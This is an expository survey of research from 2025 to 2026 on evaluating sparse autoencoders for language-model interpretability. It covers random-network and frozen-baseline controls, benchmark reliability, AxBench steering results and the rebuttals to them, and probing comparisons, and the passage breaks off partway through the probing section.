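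Judged by replies and credit, this critique was received very well. The people it criticised answered in detail, repeated the main experiment and obtained the same numbers, and one of them joined the paper. However, the critics were not outsiders. Although Makelov and Lange were newcomers in a mentoring programme, their supervisor was already one of the best-known people in the field. The method they criticised also came from a university group rather than a leading AI laboratory.

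## Sparse autoencoders tested on random networks, 2025 to 2026

Makelov, Lange and Nanda tested a patching method by adding one random layer to a working model. Critics of sparse autoencoders later randomised the whole model. An untrained model has learned no concepts, so anything an autoencoder finds in its activations must come from the text, the architecture or the autoencoder itself.

### Anthropic's control in 2023

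Bricken and colleagues ran this test in the paper that made sparse autoencoders popular. They wanted to know how much their latents reflected patterns in the text rather than what the model had learned, so they trained an autoencoder on a copy of their one-layer model with random weights. Many of its latents responded to a single token, such as "span", "file", "nature" or a full stop. Others responded to seemingly arbitrary stretches of code or of LaTeX, a typesetting language, and the team found no interpretations of these that made much sense. They concluded that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone does.

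That conclusion came from people looking at latents. The automated scores were less clear. One forum commenter recalled that the raw correlations were similar for the trained and random models, and that the trained model came out ahead only after some correction for single-token latents. Heap and colleagues later cited the same control as a case where the scores distinguished the two models effectively. Both descriptions could be right if the second refers to the corrected scores. Either way, Anthropic had already published evidence that a random network could yield many latents that are easy to describe.

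### Five versions of Pythia

In January 2025 Thomas Heap, Tim Lawson, Lucy Farnik and Laurence Aitchison repeated the test on much larger models. They used Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers also released the weights from before training. The models ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and the team trained autoencoders on the residual stream of each in five versions:

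- the ordinary trained model
- the model at "step 0", with its original weights from before any training
- a re-randomised model, with every weight replaced by random noise that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights in that matrix
- a re-randomised model that kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that stand for tokens when they enter the model, and the matrix that produces the final scores
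- a noise control, which was the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of a token's embedding each time the token occurred

In the noise control, the model receives a different vector each time the word "papers" appears, so no latent can respond to the word consistently. Heap and colleagues expected descriptions of these latents to do no better than chance.

The autoencoders used the TopK design with 32 active latents, and the researchers drew 100 latents at random from each autoencoder. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote a description of each latent and then, in the fuzzing test, judged which marked tokens activated it. The score was the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the judge rates a randomly chosen correct example above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

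In the largest model, the results for the trained version and the three random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The autoencoders also rebuilt the activations of trained and random models about equally well. The random versions had relatively low description scores in the smallest models, but the gap between them and the trained versions narrowed as the models grew. This may help explain why Anthropic's control, on a one-layer model, had looked more reassuring.

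Training the autoencoders on ten times as much text did not change the pattern. On the one-billion-parameter model, Heap and colleagues also tried a deliberately poor autoencoder with few latents, only four of which were active at a time. It reconstructed the activations clearly worse than the normal autoencoders did, but its descriptions scored about as well as theirs. The average description score therefore barely changed with the quality of the autoencoder or with whether the model had learned anything.

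Heap and colleagues measured the variation between random seeds only for the smallest model. Their re-randomised models also kept one product of training, the scale of the weights in each matrix. They suspected this was why, on several measures, these models resembled the trained model more closely than the step-0 model did. One common test, which checks how well a model predicts text when it runs on reconstructed activations, was of no use here because a random model predicts text very badly with either the original or the reconstructed activations.

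### Why a random network has anything to find

A random network scrambles its input but does not erase it. Suppose that an activation $x$ is the sum of a few directions out of a long list. The directions are the columns of a matrix $D$, and $z$ is a list, mostly zeros, of how strongly each one is present. A layer that multiplies $x$ by a random matrix $W$ produces

$$Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)\,z$$

The directions are now the columns of $WD$ instead of $D$, but $z$ is the same, so an autoencoder trained on the output can look for the same sparse list.

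Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, so Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through small random MLPs and trained autoencoders on the results. Even when the input was Gaussian noise, which has no sparse structure, the output was fairly easy to describe sparsely. Random networks may therefore create some sparse structure as well as preserve what is already in the input. They did not settle which effect matters more in a transformer.

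Token identity is the easiest information for a randomised network to pass on, and a latent can track it without the model understanding the words. In a fully re-randomised Pythia, one latent at layer 20 was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The Llama model did not identify this pattern and described the latent as nouns for people or entities with possession of, or authority over, something. In the version that kept its embeddings, another latent was active on the letters "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and "Dovlatov".

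### A measure that did separate the models

Heap and colleagues had expected trained models to have more abstract latents, and they looked for a simple number that would show it. They took the passages that activated a latent most strongly and worked out what share $p_t$ of its total activation fell on each distinct token $t$. The entropy of these shares is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

A latent that is active on only one token has zero entropy, and its entropy rises as the activation spreads over more tokens.

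In the trained models, entropy increased from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent broader concepts. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. But high entropy alone does not show that latents are meaningful. The noise control had consistently high entropy because its latents were active on many different tokens with no pattern that anyone could describe.

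The clearest difference between the trained and random versions of the largest model appeared when Heap and colleagues plotted each latent's entropy against its description score. In the random versions, descriptions were less accurate for latents that responded to more tokens. The trained version also had latents that responded to many different tokens but still had accurate descriptions. An average over 100 latents hides that group because a single-token latent with an obvious description counts as much as an abstract one.

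The trained model also had many simple latents. Heap and colleagues print three examples from it. One, from layer 0, is active on "Security". Another, from layer 8, is described as being about economic concepts and growth, but in its top three passages it is active only on "Development" and, once, on "Authority". A researcher who wants evidence of learned concepts would have to exclude latents like these from both models before comparing the models.

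### "Dead salmon" and the replies

Some readers likened the result to the dead salmon study, in which a brain scanner seemed to detect activity in a dead fish. People who worked on autoencoders mostly accepted the measurements but disputed what followed from them. Leo Gao, the first author of OpenAI's autoencoder paper, attributed the result to faulty evaluation methods and was ready to bet that latents from random networks were much worse than those from real language models. Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks, who had helped create SAEBench, the standard set of tests for autoencoders, also replied. One reader summarized their replies, and those of other researchers, as accepting the results but attributing them partly to the automated description method.

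A forum commenter who had published latents from trained models made the case in more detail. Anthropic had already run a random-weights control in its first autoencoder paper, so the idea was not new. Single-token latents are the easiest kind to describe, since a language model can check the prediction "active on this token", and the commenter pointed out that all the sample latents from random models in the newer paper's appendix were single-token. The commenter still called the newer paper novel and a valid contribution, because it ran the controls across many layers of a much larger model and included many other experiments.

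The 2023 control and the entropy results are both good evidence for the point about single-token latents. These latents explain the high scores, but they also raise the average for trained models, so the scores are still not reliable evidence. Gao concedes even more by blaming the evaluation methods. If those methods are at fault, earlier papers that relied on average scores to show their latents were meaningful also need better evidence.

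Another participant was not surprised that autoencoders learned features of the data instead of features of the model. This is a more serious worry than inflated scores, and a better measure of abstractness would not remove it. A latent can follow a real pattern in the text and have an accurate description without contributing to the model's answer.

### Comparing the dictionaries directly

Researchers can also skip the descriptions and compare the learned directions, which together form the autoencoder's dictionary. For each direction in one dictionary, they find the most similar direction in the other, then average these similarities to get the mean max cosine similarity. One forum commenter reported values above 0.95 for two dictionaries trained on the same model from different random seeds. For a dictionary from a trained model and one from a randomised model, the commenter remembered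 a value below 0.3.

The low figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because two networks with different weights have no reason to store the same concept along the same direction. Their dictionaries could differ even if both were equally meaningful. The high figure is better evidence, because a dictionary that comes out the same every time presumably reflects something in the activations.

Later work found much less agreement between seeds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 latents on one component of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the latents were shared across seeds. In a blog post, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, reported that a pair of TopK autoencoders shared about 53% of their latents and that wider ones overlapped less. Many of the latents without a counterpart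 were still interpretable.

These studies counted latents with a close match instead of averaging similarities, so their percentages are not directly comparable with 0.95. But they show that an autoencoder's random starting point strongly influences which latents it finds. An autoencoder that produces one of many possible interpretable lists may still be useful, but it has not found the list of concepts the model actually uses.

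### A new title at ICLR

The Bristol paper was first titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. ICLR accepted it for 2026 as *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. The old title could lead readers to doubt the autoencoders themselves. The new title's claim is about the scores and is close to what Gao had said a year earlier.

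Heap and colleagues also write in the accepted version that latents from trained transformers are more complex and abstract, especially in later layers, and that their results do not imply that autoencoders fail to learn meaningful features from real models. They discuss Anthropic's control and a contrary result from chess, where Karvonen and others had found that autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. They suggest that language suits a method for finding sparse patterns because its concepts, such as "serendipitous", tend to appear rarely, while a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare.

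The discussion did not overturn the measurements. In the abstract of the accepted version, Heap and colleagues still report similar scores for trained and random models "in many settings", and they call for routine random baselines and for measures aimed at abstractness. Nobody in the discussion had given a reason to reject either recommendation. Anthropic's 2023 example evidently had not made such baselines routine, so the complaint that the control was not new is also an argument for repeating it.

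### Random autoencoders on a trained model

Heap and colleagues randomised the model and trained the autoencoder normally. A high score in this setup shows that the score does not depend on what the model learned. The opposite experiment uses the trained model but keeps some of the autoencoder's weights random. If the autoencoder still scores high, the score does not depend on learning those weights.

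The "Stark" latent is a real discovery by an autoencoder, in that the random network's activations did contain a direction for that token, but the network had not learned it. Conversely, a trained model may represent the sentiment of a text so strongly that one of tens of thousands of random directions happens to correlate with it. The model has then learned the concept, but the autoencoder has not found its direction.

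Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran the second kind of experiment, but they began with artificial data so that they would know the true directions. They chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each sample by adding up about 20 of them. The autoencoders had exactly 3,200 latents and the correct level of sparsity. A direction counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's direction was above 0.8.

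When all the directions were equally common, two leading designs, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, explained 67% of the variance in the data but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as is usual in practice, both designs explained 71% of the variance. JumpReLU recovered 225 directions (7%) and BatchTopK recovered 297 (9%), almost all of them among the most common.

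The 9% figure is less damning than it seems because, given the range of frequencies in this test, the most common 9% of directions account for roughly 60% of all activity, according to an independent calculation. An autoencoder that found only these would capture most of what is present in a typical sample, but miss nearly every rare concept. This reasoning doesn't apply to the test with equal frequencies, which is therefore stronger evidence that an autoencoder can rebuild data well from the wrong parts.

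The result also depends on the number of directions per dimension. Heap and colleagues had used artificial data with 512 directions in 256 dimensions, about five of them active at once, and a well-tuned autoencoder recovered the directions almost perfectly. Korznikov and colleagues chose 32 directions per dimension because real autoencoders often have that many latents per dimension. But researchers choose the number of latents, and nobody knows how many concepts a real model represents.

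*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* states in the abstract of its February 2026 version that sparse autoencoders recover only 9% of true features. The abstract listed in 2026 by ICML, another of the main machine learning conferences, gives 7–9% for three of four designs. The fourth, TopK, which OpenAI had used for GPT-4, did better, so the task was difficult but not impossible.

Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparison on SynthSAEBench, an artificial dataset with more realistic correlations between features. With 20 active latents, TopK reached a mean max cosine similarity of 0.64 with the true directions, against 0.31 to 0.44 for the other three designs. Ranking all eight autoencoders by variance explained gave almost the same order as ranking them by recovery of the true directions. Better reconstruction may therefore indicate that an autoencoder has found more of the right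 directions, although good reconstruction does not prove that it has found them.

### What the frozen baselines scored

For the tests on real models, the team trained each autoencoder normally and in three restricted forms. A frozen decoder keeps its random initial directions, so training changes only the encoder, which determines when each latent is active. A frozen encoder keeps its random initial weights, which largely fix the contexts that activate each latent, so training changes only the thresholds and the decoder. A soft-frozen decoder can adjust its directions as long as each keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. Each autoencoder took about 12 hours to train on a single GPU, so a university group could easily run the same checks.

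They scored the autoencoders on several tasks. In sparse probing, a classifier has to recognise a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, from the single most relevant latent, and guessing scores 0.5. In causal editing, the researcher transfers some latents from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The editing score is the average of two parts, success in changing the intended fact and success in leaving the others alone. These are the results for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model with 26 layers:

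| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

According to the abstract, the baselines match fully trained autoencoders, with 0.69 against 0.72 in probing and 0.73 against 0.72 in editing. But the 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder, which did best in probing, and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen decoder, which did best in editing. No single baseline matched the trained autoencoder on both. The frozen decoder also had a slight advantage, because the team drew its directions to match the overall spread of the model's real activations.

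The automated descriptions gave similar results. GPT-4o mini described 200 latents from each autoencoder and predicted which passages would activate them. Its average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one (0.87 in the abstract). Good descriptions were much rarer when the encoder was frozen at random values, with only about 30% of latents scoring above 0.7. Some latents in the restricted autoencoders did have plausible meanings, such as expressions of time that refer to future events and deadlines.

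Korznikov and colleagues also tested for significance over three random seeds. The fully trained autoencoder did significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons, 20 of 30 editing comparisons, and all 30 comparisons of variance explained. Training therefore usually helped, though often by less than readers of earlier papers might have expected.

### How random the best baseline was

The soft-frozen decoder did best overall, so it matters whether it counts as random. Korznikov and colleagues argue that it does. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the chance that any of about 74,000 random directions starts within the permitted distance of a given concept is less than one in $10^{315}$. They conclude that the decoder is very unlikely to line up with real concepts, and that its good scores must come from combining nearly random directions efficiently.

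That calculation sets the bar at a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the concept. A latent can learn a great deal without reaching it. Let $r$ be a latent's random starting direction and $f$ a concept's direction at right angles to it. The latent is free to move to

$$v = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f$$

This vector has length one and a similarity of exactly 0.8 with $r$, so it satisfies the restriction. Its similarity with the concept is 0.6, while the similarity between two random directions in a space of this size is typically about 0.02. So every latent in the soft-frozen decoder could learn a substantial part of a real direction.

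Korznikov and colleagues' own results for tighter limits fit this reading, at least for editing. The editing score fell from 0.728 with a minimum similarity of 0.8 to 0.712 with 0.9 and 0.681 with 0.95. They describe these scores as largely stable. But a completely frozen decoder with the same kind of random starting directions scored only 0.562, so even a little freedom to adjust the directions made a large difference. Probing scores showed no such trend, and the completely frozen decoder did slightly better on probing than the soft-frozen ones.

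The editing score has a further problem, because an edit that does nothing would get about 0.5 for leaving the other facts alone, even though it fails to change the intended one. The frozen decoder's 0.554 is barely above that. At a later layer of Gemma and in Llama 3 8B, every autoencoder scored between 0.48 and 0.53, including the fully trained ones. One restricted autoencoder in Llama had collapsed, explaining none of the variance and performing at chance on probing, and it still scored 0.485. The baselines matched the trained autoencoders' scores in these cases because none of them could edit facts properly.

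The frozen baselines still expose a weakness in the tests. A classifier using one latent, chosen from 74,000 with random directions, recognised concepts almost as well as it did with a fully trained autoencoder. The team points out that with so many latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. A good probing score is therefore not enough to show that an autoencoder has found the model's own directions.

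Like the Bristol group, Korznikov and colleagues narrowed their conclusion. In February they wrote that autoencoders in their current state "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". In the later version, they describe the findings as a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend that anyone proposing a new design train the three frozen baselines alongside it and report the gap on each test. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion much better, since the trained autoencoders won most of the comparisons.

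### An audit of the benchmark

Both groups had relied on published tests. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), David Chanin examined how good those tests were, including SAEBench, which he had helped to write. He checked how much a score changes when the same autoencoder is tested again with a different random seed, whether scores on artificial data agree with the known right answer, and whether the tests can tell earlier and later stages of an autoencoder's training apart.

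Two tests failed on more than one of these counts at their standard settings, and Chanin advised researchers to stop using them. One, Targeted Probe Perturbation, checks whether removing the latents for one concept leaves a classifier's ability to detect other concepts unchanged. The other, Spurious Correlation Removal, checks whether removing latents can stop a classifier from relying on a misleading shortcut, such as guessing a person's profession from their gender. The remaining tests were also noisier and worse at telling autoencoders apart than researchers had assumed.

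The audit supports the complaint that good benchmark scores prove little, but weakens some of the evidence for it. Korznikov and colleagues took their probing and editing tests from SAEBench and used three seeds per comparison. They found no significant advantage for the trained autoencoder in 19 of the 60 comparisons on those two tests. A noisy test with so few runs can easily miss a real difference, so these results cannot show that the restricted autoencoders were just as good.

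## Steering tests and their rebuttal, 2024 to 2026

Steering a model with a latent shows whether the latent can affect the output, which description scores cannot measure. The effect may still come through a pathway that is normally dormant.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda turned from patching to steering tests in May 2024, a few months after their dispute with the Stanford group.

### A comparison with labelled features

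They went back to indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small and described each sentence by three attributes: the name that occurs once (the right answer), the repeated name, and the order of the two. For each value of an attribute, the team made a feature by averaging activations. The feature for Mary as the right answer is

$$u_{\text{Mary}} = \text{mean}(a \mid \text{answer is Mary}) - \text{mean}(a)$$

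where $a$ is the output of an attention head or another activation in the circuit. To make the model treat Mike as the answer, they subtracted $u_{\text{Mary}}$ and added $u_{\text{Mike}}$. They counted the edit as accurate if the model then predicted the same next token as it did after a patch from a real sentence with Mike in Mary's place.

Each autoencoder edit was likewise limited to removing one latent and adding one. The researchers chose either the latents whose activity best matched the two names or the pair that brought the activation closest to the target. They also measured how much of the activation each edit removed, because an autoencoder with a separate latent for every combination of names and order could otherwise pass the test by overwriting the whole activation.

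The first version of *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reported that the latents were less successful than the labelled features at controlling the model. Within weeks, Makelov ran a more careful search and reached a different conclusion. In *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task* (2024), Makelov, Lange and Nanda called their first way of choosing autoencoders "unfair to SAEs". Makelov now used better training recipes and, for each place in the model, kept the autoencoder whose edits came closest to the target activations. Gated autoencoders, which decide separately whether a latent is active and how strongly, almost matched the labelled features. TopK autoencoders with only three active latents, one for each attribute, did better than the gated ones in most cases. The new results appeared in a workshop paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised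 Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task*.

The match held for autoencoders trained on sentences from the task itself, while those trained on general web text did worse. It also depended on ignoring what the latents meant, since choosing them by meaning made the edits noticeably less accurate. The final version, *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025), has a more positive abstract than the first and describes gated and TopK autoencoders as "competitive with supervised features". It also includes a control that Korznikov and colleagues later recommended to everyone, an autoencoder with a frozen random decoder. That autoencoder did much worse, so the learned directions mattered on this task.

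Makelov, with Monson and Adebayo, also tested latents on freer text in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Controlling Open-Ended Text Generation*, which used small models that write children's stories. In a significant number of cases, a single latent offered a better trade-off between steering and coherence than an ordinary steering vector.

### How AxBench worked

The best-known negative result came from *AxBench*, a large benchmark released in January 2025 (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). It compared about a dozen ways of steering a model or detecting a concept in its activations. Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and Christopher Potts, who helped create the benchmark, had been on the other side of the patching dispute and had all signed the reply to Makelov. The team thanked Nanda for suggestions on how to select latents.

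They used the instruction-following versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with the Gemma Scope autoencoders at two layers of each. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia, a website that hosts automated descriptions of latents. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 responses that included it, and Gemma wrote 72 ordinary responses for contrast. At the prices the team quotes, these examples cost less than a cent per concept. The detection test also included harder negative examples, which used a related word in a different sense.

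In the steering test, a method had to bring the concept into the model's responses to ordinary instructions. A language model rated each response from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept ($C$), for following the instruction ($I$) and for fluency ($F$). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

A zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero, so a model that writes only about the concept gets no credit. The team tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the best on five instructions and reported the score on five others.

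The researchers tested each autoencoder twice, once with the latent that the description came from and once with the latent that best detected the concept in the labelled examples. Difference of means, the simplest alternative, subtracts the average activation on the ordinary responses from the average on those with the concept. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights, and LoReFT does so by training a small edit to its activations. Wu and colleagues also tested their own method, ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both detection and steering.

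| Method | Detection, average (0.5 is chance) | Steering, average (0 to 2) | Steering, 9B layer 20 | Steering, 9B layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Autoencoder latent | 0.695 | 0.165 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
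| Latent chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 | 0.186 | 0.143 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 | 0.108 | 0.099 |

### What the scores measured

The paper's subtitle, "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders", is true of prompting and difference of means for steering. Linear probes, however, steered worse than the latents, although they were among the best detectors. In the later layer of the larger model, difference of means also beat the latents on only 52% of concepts.

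The detection scores are weaker evidence about what the autoencoders had learned. A classifier that used only word counts and no model activations scored 0.914, so vocabulary was enough to pass most of the test. Using labels to choose the latent did not improve steering, but it raised the autoencoders' detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, which suggests that poor descriptions caused much of the original shortfall in detection.

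Poor descriptions lowered only the autoencoders' scores. If Neuronpedia describes a latent for the name "Stark" as a latent for ownership, prompting and fine-tuning work from that description and produce text about ownership, while the latent produces "Stark" and scores zero. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the autoencoders did poorly at least partly because automated descriptions tend to be about single tokens and miss broader ideas. The autoencoders for the 2B model may also have done worse because they were trained on its base version, before instruction tuning. This cannot be the main explanation, because the latents steered about as badly in the 9B model.

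The team had a stake in ReFT-r1, and the test suited it because ReFT-r1 was trained to raise the probability of responses that contain the concept, which is much of what the judge rewarded. But LoRA and LoReFT were trained for the same goal, and prompting, in which the team had no stake, clearly won.

### Setting aside the latents that don't steer

In the first detailed rebuttal, *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) attributed poor steering results to the choice of latents. They distinguished latents that recognise something in the input from latents that change the output. A latent in an early layer of Gemma responded to the word "primary". When they amplified it, the model wrote nothing about the concept until, at very high strength, it repeated "school school school", as if continuing from "primary". Amplifying a latent for hair in a later layer produced a fairly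 natural sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

They proposed a quick test to find the second kind. Multiplying a latent's direction by the matrix that produces the model's final scores gives a list of tokens that the latent should promote. The researcher raises the latent while the model reads "In my experience," and checks whether those tokens become more likely:

$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

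Here $p$ and $r$ are the probability and rank of the highest-ranked token on the list, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. On the 9B model, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 gave steering scores of 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues described this as a two- to threefold improvement that made autoencoders competitive with supervised methods.

That comparison is with the scores in AxBench. When Arad and colleagues reran the test without the filter, the latents scored 0.293 and 0.387, so the filter multiplied the scores by only 1.9 and 1.2. At layer 31, three quarters of the rise came from rerunning the test rather than from the filter. Arad and colleagues suggested that different instructions or an unstable judge might explain the higher unfiltered scores. They did not rerun the rival methods, whose scores might also have risen.

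The filter also makes the task easier. It drops a concept from the average instead of finding a better latent for it, while the competing methods' scores cover all 500 concepts. In a sample of latents from every layer, a threshold of just 0.01 removed about 60%. The result is useful for identifying which latents can steer, but the filter may have removed the particular concept someone needs.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 autoencoders on three models. Without filtering the latents, they got steering scores of 0.133 to 0.171, close to those in AxBench. When they selected the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its top next token, the scores rose to 0.328 on Gemma 2 2B, 0.399 on Qwen 2.5 3B and 0.289 on Gemma 2 9B. Selecting latents by output score gave lower scores on all three models. But they tried several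 groups of latents for each autoencoder and kept the group that steered best, which biases the reported scores upward.

They also tested whether autoencoders with higher automated interpretability scores steered better. The rank correlation was 0.30, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Among the latents selected for steering, it fell to 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero. Interpretability scores were therefore little help in identifying autoencoders that steered well, even when the model had real concepts to find.

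Later work has not settled on a way to choose latents for steering. *From Input to Output* (2026) compares filters at every level of strictness on AxBench concepts in Gemma 2 2B. Its new filter did 23% better than no filter and 30.5% better than the output score, which implies that the output score did slightly worse than no filter. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports better steering from combining similar latents. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) uses the angles between latents' directions to predict which ones will steer before testing them, and criticises earlier work for mostly choosing latents in retrospect.

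### Labels from Stack Exchange

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen, two researchers at the Technical University of Denmark, published the most direct rebuttal, "Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders *can* outperform simple baselines". They replaced the automated descriptions with tags that people had given their own posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball" on the sports forum.

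For every latent and tag, they measured how well the latent's activity predicted the tag, adjusting the measure to make rare and common tags comparable. They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with a very low output score, then kept the 50 best matches in each forum. They steered Gemma 2 9B with each latent, choosing the strength separately for each match. They had developed the method on layer 32 with seven of the forums, so layer 17 and the other four forums served as a check.

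On several forums the latents scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench (roughly 0.6), but still below prompting. The subtitle is therefore fair if the simple baseline is difference of means, at least as AxBench measured it, but not if it is a prompt.

The judge rated the presence of the concept, fluency and instruction-following separately. The latents came close to prompting on the first, so most of the remaining gap was in the other two. When asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model with a raised "China" latent recommended the Forbidden City and scored zero. With a raised "alcohol" latent, it correctly gave the French for "good evening", then advised the user to drink responsibly, and scored 1.5. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves call this kind of steering "controlled damage" and doubt its value in products.

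Arad and colleagues partly attribute AxBench's low scores to Wu and colleagues using a single steering strength for all latents, but AxBench chose the strength separately for each concept. Arad and colleagues' other evidence, which points to the choice of latents, is more convincing. Latents from their pipeline steered better than random ones even with the original Neuronpedia labels, and leaving out the output score made only a modest difference. This does not fit well with their view that a latent's response to inputs is a poor guide to how well it steers.

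Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the same method. A separate attempt to imitate Golden Gate Claude, by making that model mention the Eiffel Tower constantly, had more success with a different autoencoder. Even so, steering with a hand-picked latent scored only 0.44, against 1.67 for a prompt.

### Whether the labels changed the method

Wu and colleagues had already tried giving the autoencoders labels, which did not improve steering. But they fixed the concept first and then looked for a latent. Jørgensen and Hansen searched latents and tags together and kept only the best matches, so a tag without a good latent dropped out. That is a reasonable way to find out what an autoencoder has learned, but it is a different task from steering towards a concept someone else has chosen.

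Anyone with a few hundred posts labeled as being about baseball can also compute a difference of means, without an autoencoder. A fair test would fit difference of means, ReFT-r1 and LoRA to the same tagged posts and compare them with the latents on the same tags. Jørgensen and Hansen instead took those methods' scores from AxBench, which had used different concepts and layers. Prompting scored higher on the tags than on Neuronpedia's labels, possibly because the tags are simpler, and LoRA might have done so too.

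The rebuttal succeeds against the strongest reading of AxBench, that latents are poor directions for steering. AxBench's scores depended on the quality of both the directions and their labels, and some of the directions work well with better labels. The rebuttal doesn't restore the main attraction of autoencoders, which is that they need no labels. It makes a better case for using them in research. If a latent predicts a human tag and also makes the model write about that subject, its label is more trustworthy than one based on activations alone.

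The AxBench team responded partly with a joke. Aryaman Arora, one of the two lead authors, asked on Twitter whether anyone had "ever written a diss track of your paper". Potts responded in June 2026 with a rap that mocked autoencoders in one verse and the Stanford group's own causal methods in the next, and he annotated the lyrics.

In the annotations, Potts did not dispute Jørgensen and Hansen's measurements, but argued that supervision always enters supposedly unsupervised methods, because researchers adjust the set-up until the results look right or choose training data to suit the task. Potts's example was Makelov, Lange and Nanda's task-trained autoencoders. Potts also estimated that retraining Gemma Scope would cost more than $200,000 in computing, and thought that thousands or even millions of small supervised models would in many respects be cheaper than one large autoencoder.

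Potts restated AxBench's claim as one about this kind of steering, where autoencoders were not competitive and no method that works on activations did better than a prompt. Jørgensen and Hansen accept that no such method did better, but think prompting can be an unfair baseline because developers train these models to follow instructions.

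## Probing tests and Google DeepMind's change of course, early 2025

AxBench tested detection as well as steering, but a simple count of words did well on its detection test. In February 2025, a month after AxBench appeared, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that, in a much broader test, probes built on autoencoders had no consistent advantage over simpler ones. In March, the Google DeepMind team reported a similar failure on a safety task and gave fundamental work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

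### Why a few latents might beat the whole activation

An ordinary linear probe is dense, meaning that it puts a weight on every one of the thousands of numbers in an activation. A sparse probe picks a small set $I$ of latents and puts weights only on those:

$$\text{score}(x) = b + \sum_{i \in I} w_i\, f_i(x)$$

Either kind of probe can learn the wrong thing. Suppose every harmful request in the training data is an order, while many of the harmless ones are questions. A probe may learn to use question marks as evidence that a request is harmless, and then miss a harmful question. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind thought a dense probe was more prone to such mistakes because it can combine many weak signals. They assumed that harmful intent was a fairly simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger and violence, and that the autoencoder had a latent or a small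 cluster of latents for each. If so, a probe limited to a few latents would use those and keep working on unfamiliar data.

The encoder computes the latents from the activation, so they cannot contain information that the activation lacks, and in practice they lose some. Both groups therefore expected dense probes to perform better when training data was plentiful and resembled the test data. They hoped sparse probes would do better in harder conditions, where a simpler rule might matter more than the lost information.

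Some evidence for this already existed. In October 2024, Anthropic described classifiers for biology-related misuse on the Transformer Circuits Thread. On synthetic text, classifiers using latents did about as well as those using raw activations, or slightly better. On a dataset labelled "human", the classifiers using raw activations did slightly better. Kantamneni and Engels had also reported, in a forum post a few months before their paper, gains from sparse probes when training data was scarce or mislabelled.

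### 113 datasets and five rival methods

Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels, both at MIT, led the study in Neel Nanda's group at MATS. Nanda was the senior author and Rajamanoharan was a co-author, so the February and March results came from overlapping teams.

Their 113 datasets each pose a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether one sentence follows from another, or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. In the main experiments, they took the activation at the last token of each text from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and passed it through the Gemma Scope autoencoders. They ranked the latents by how much their average activity differed between positive and negative training examples:

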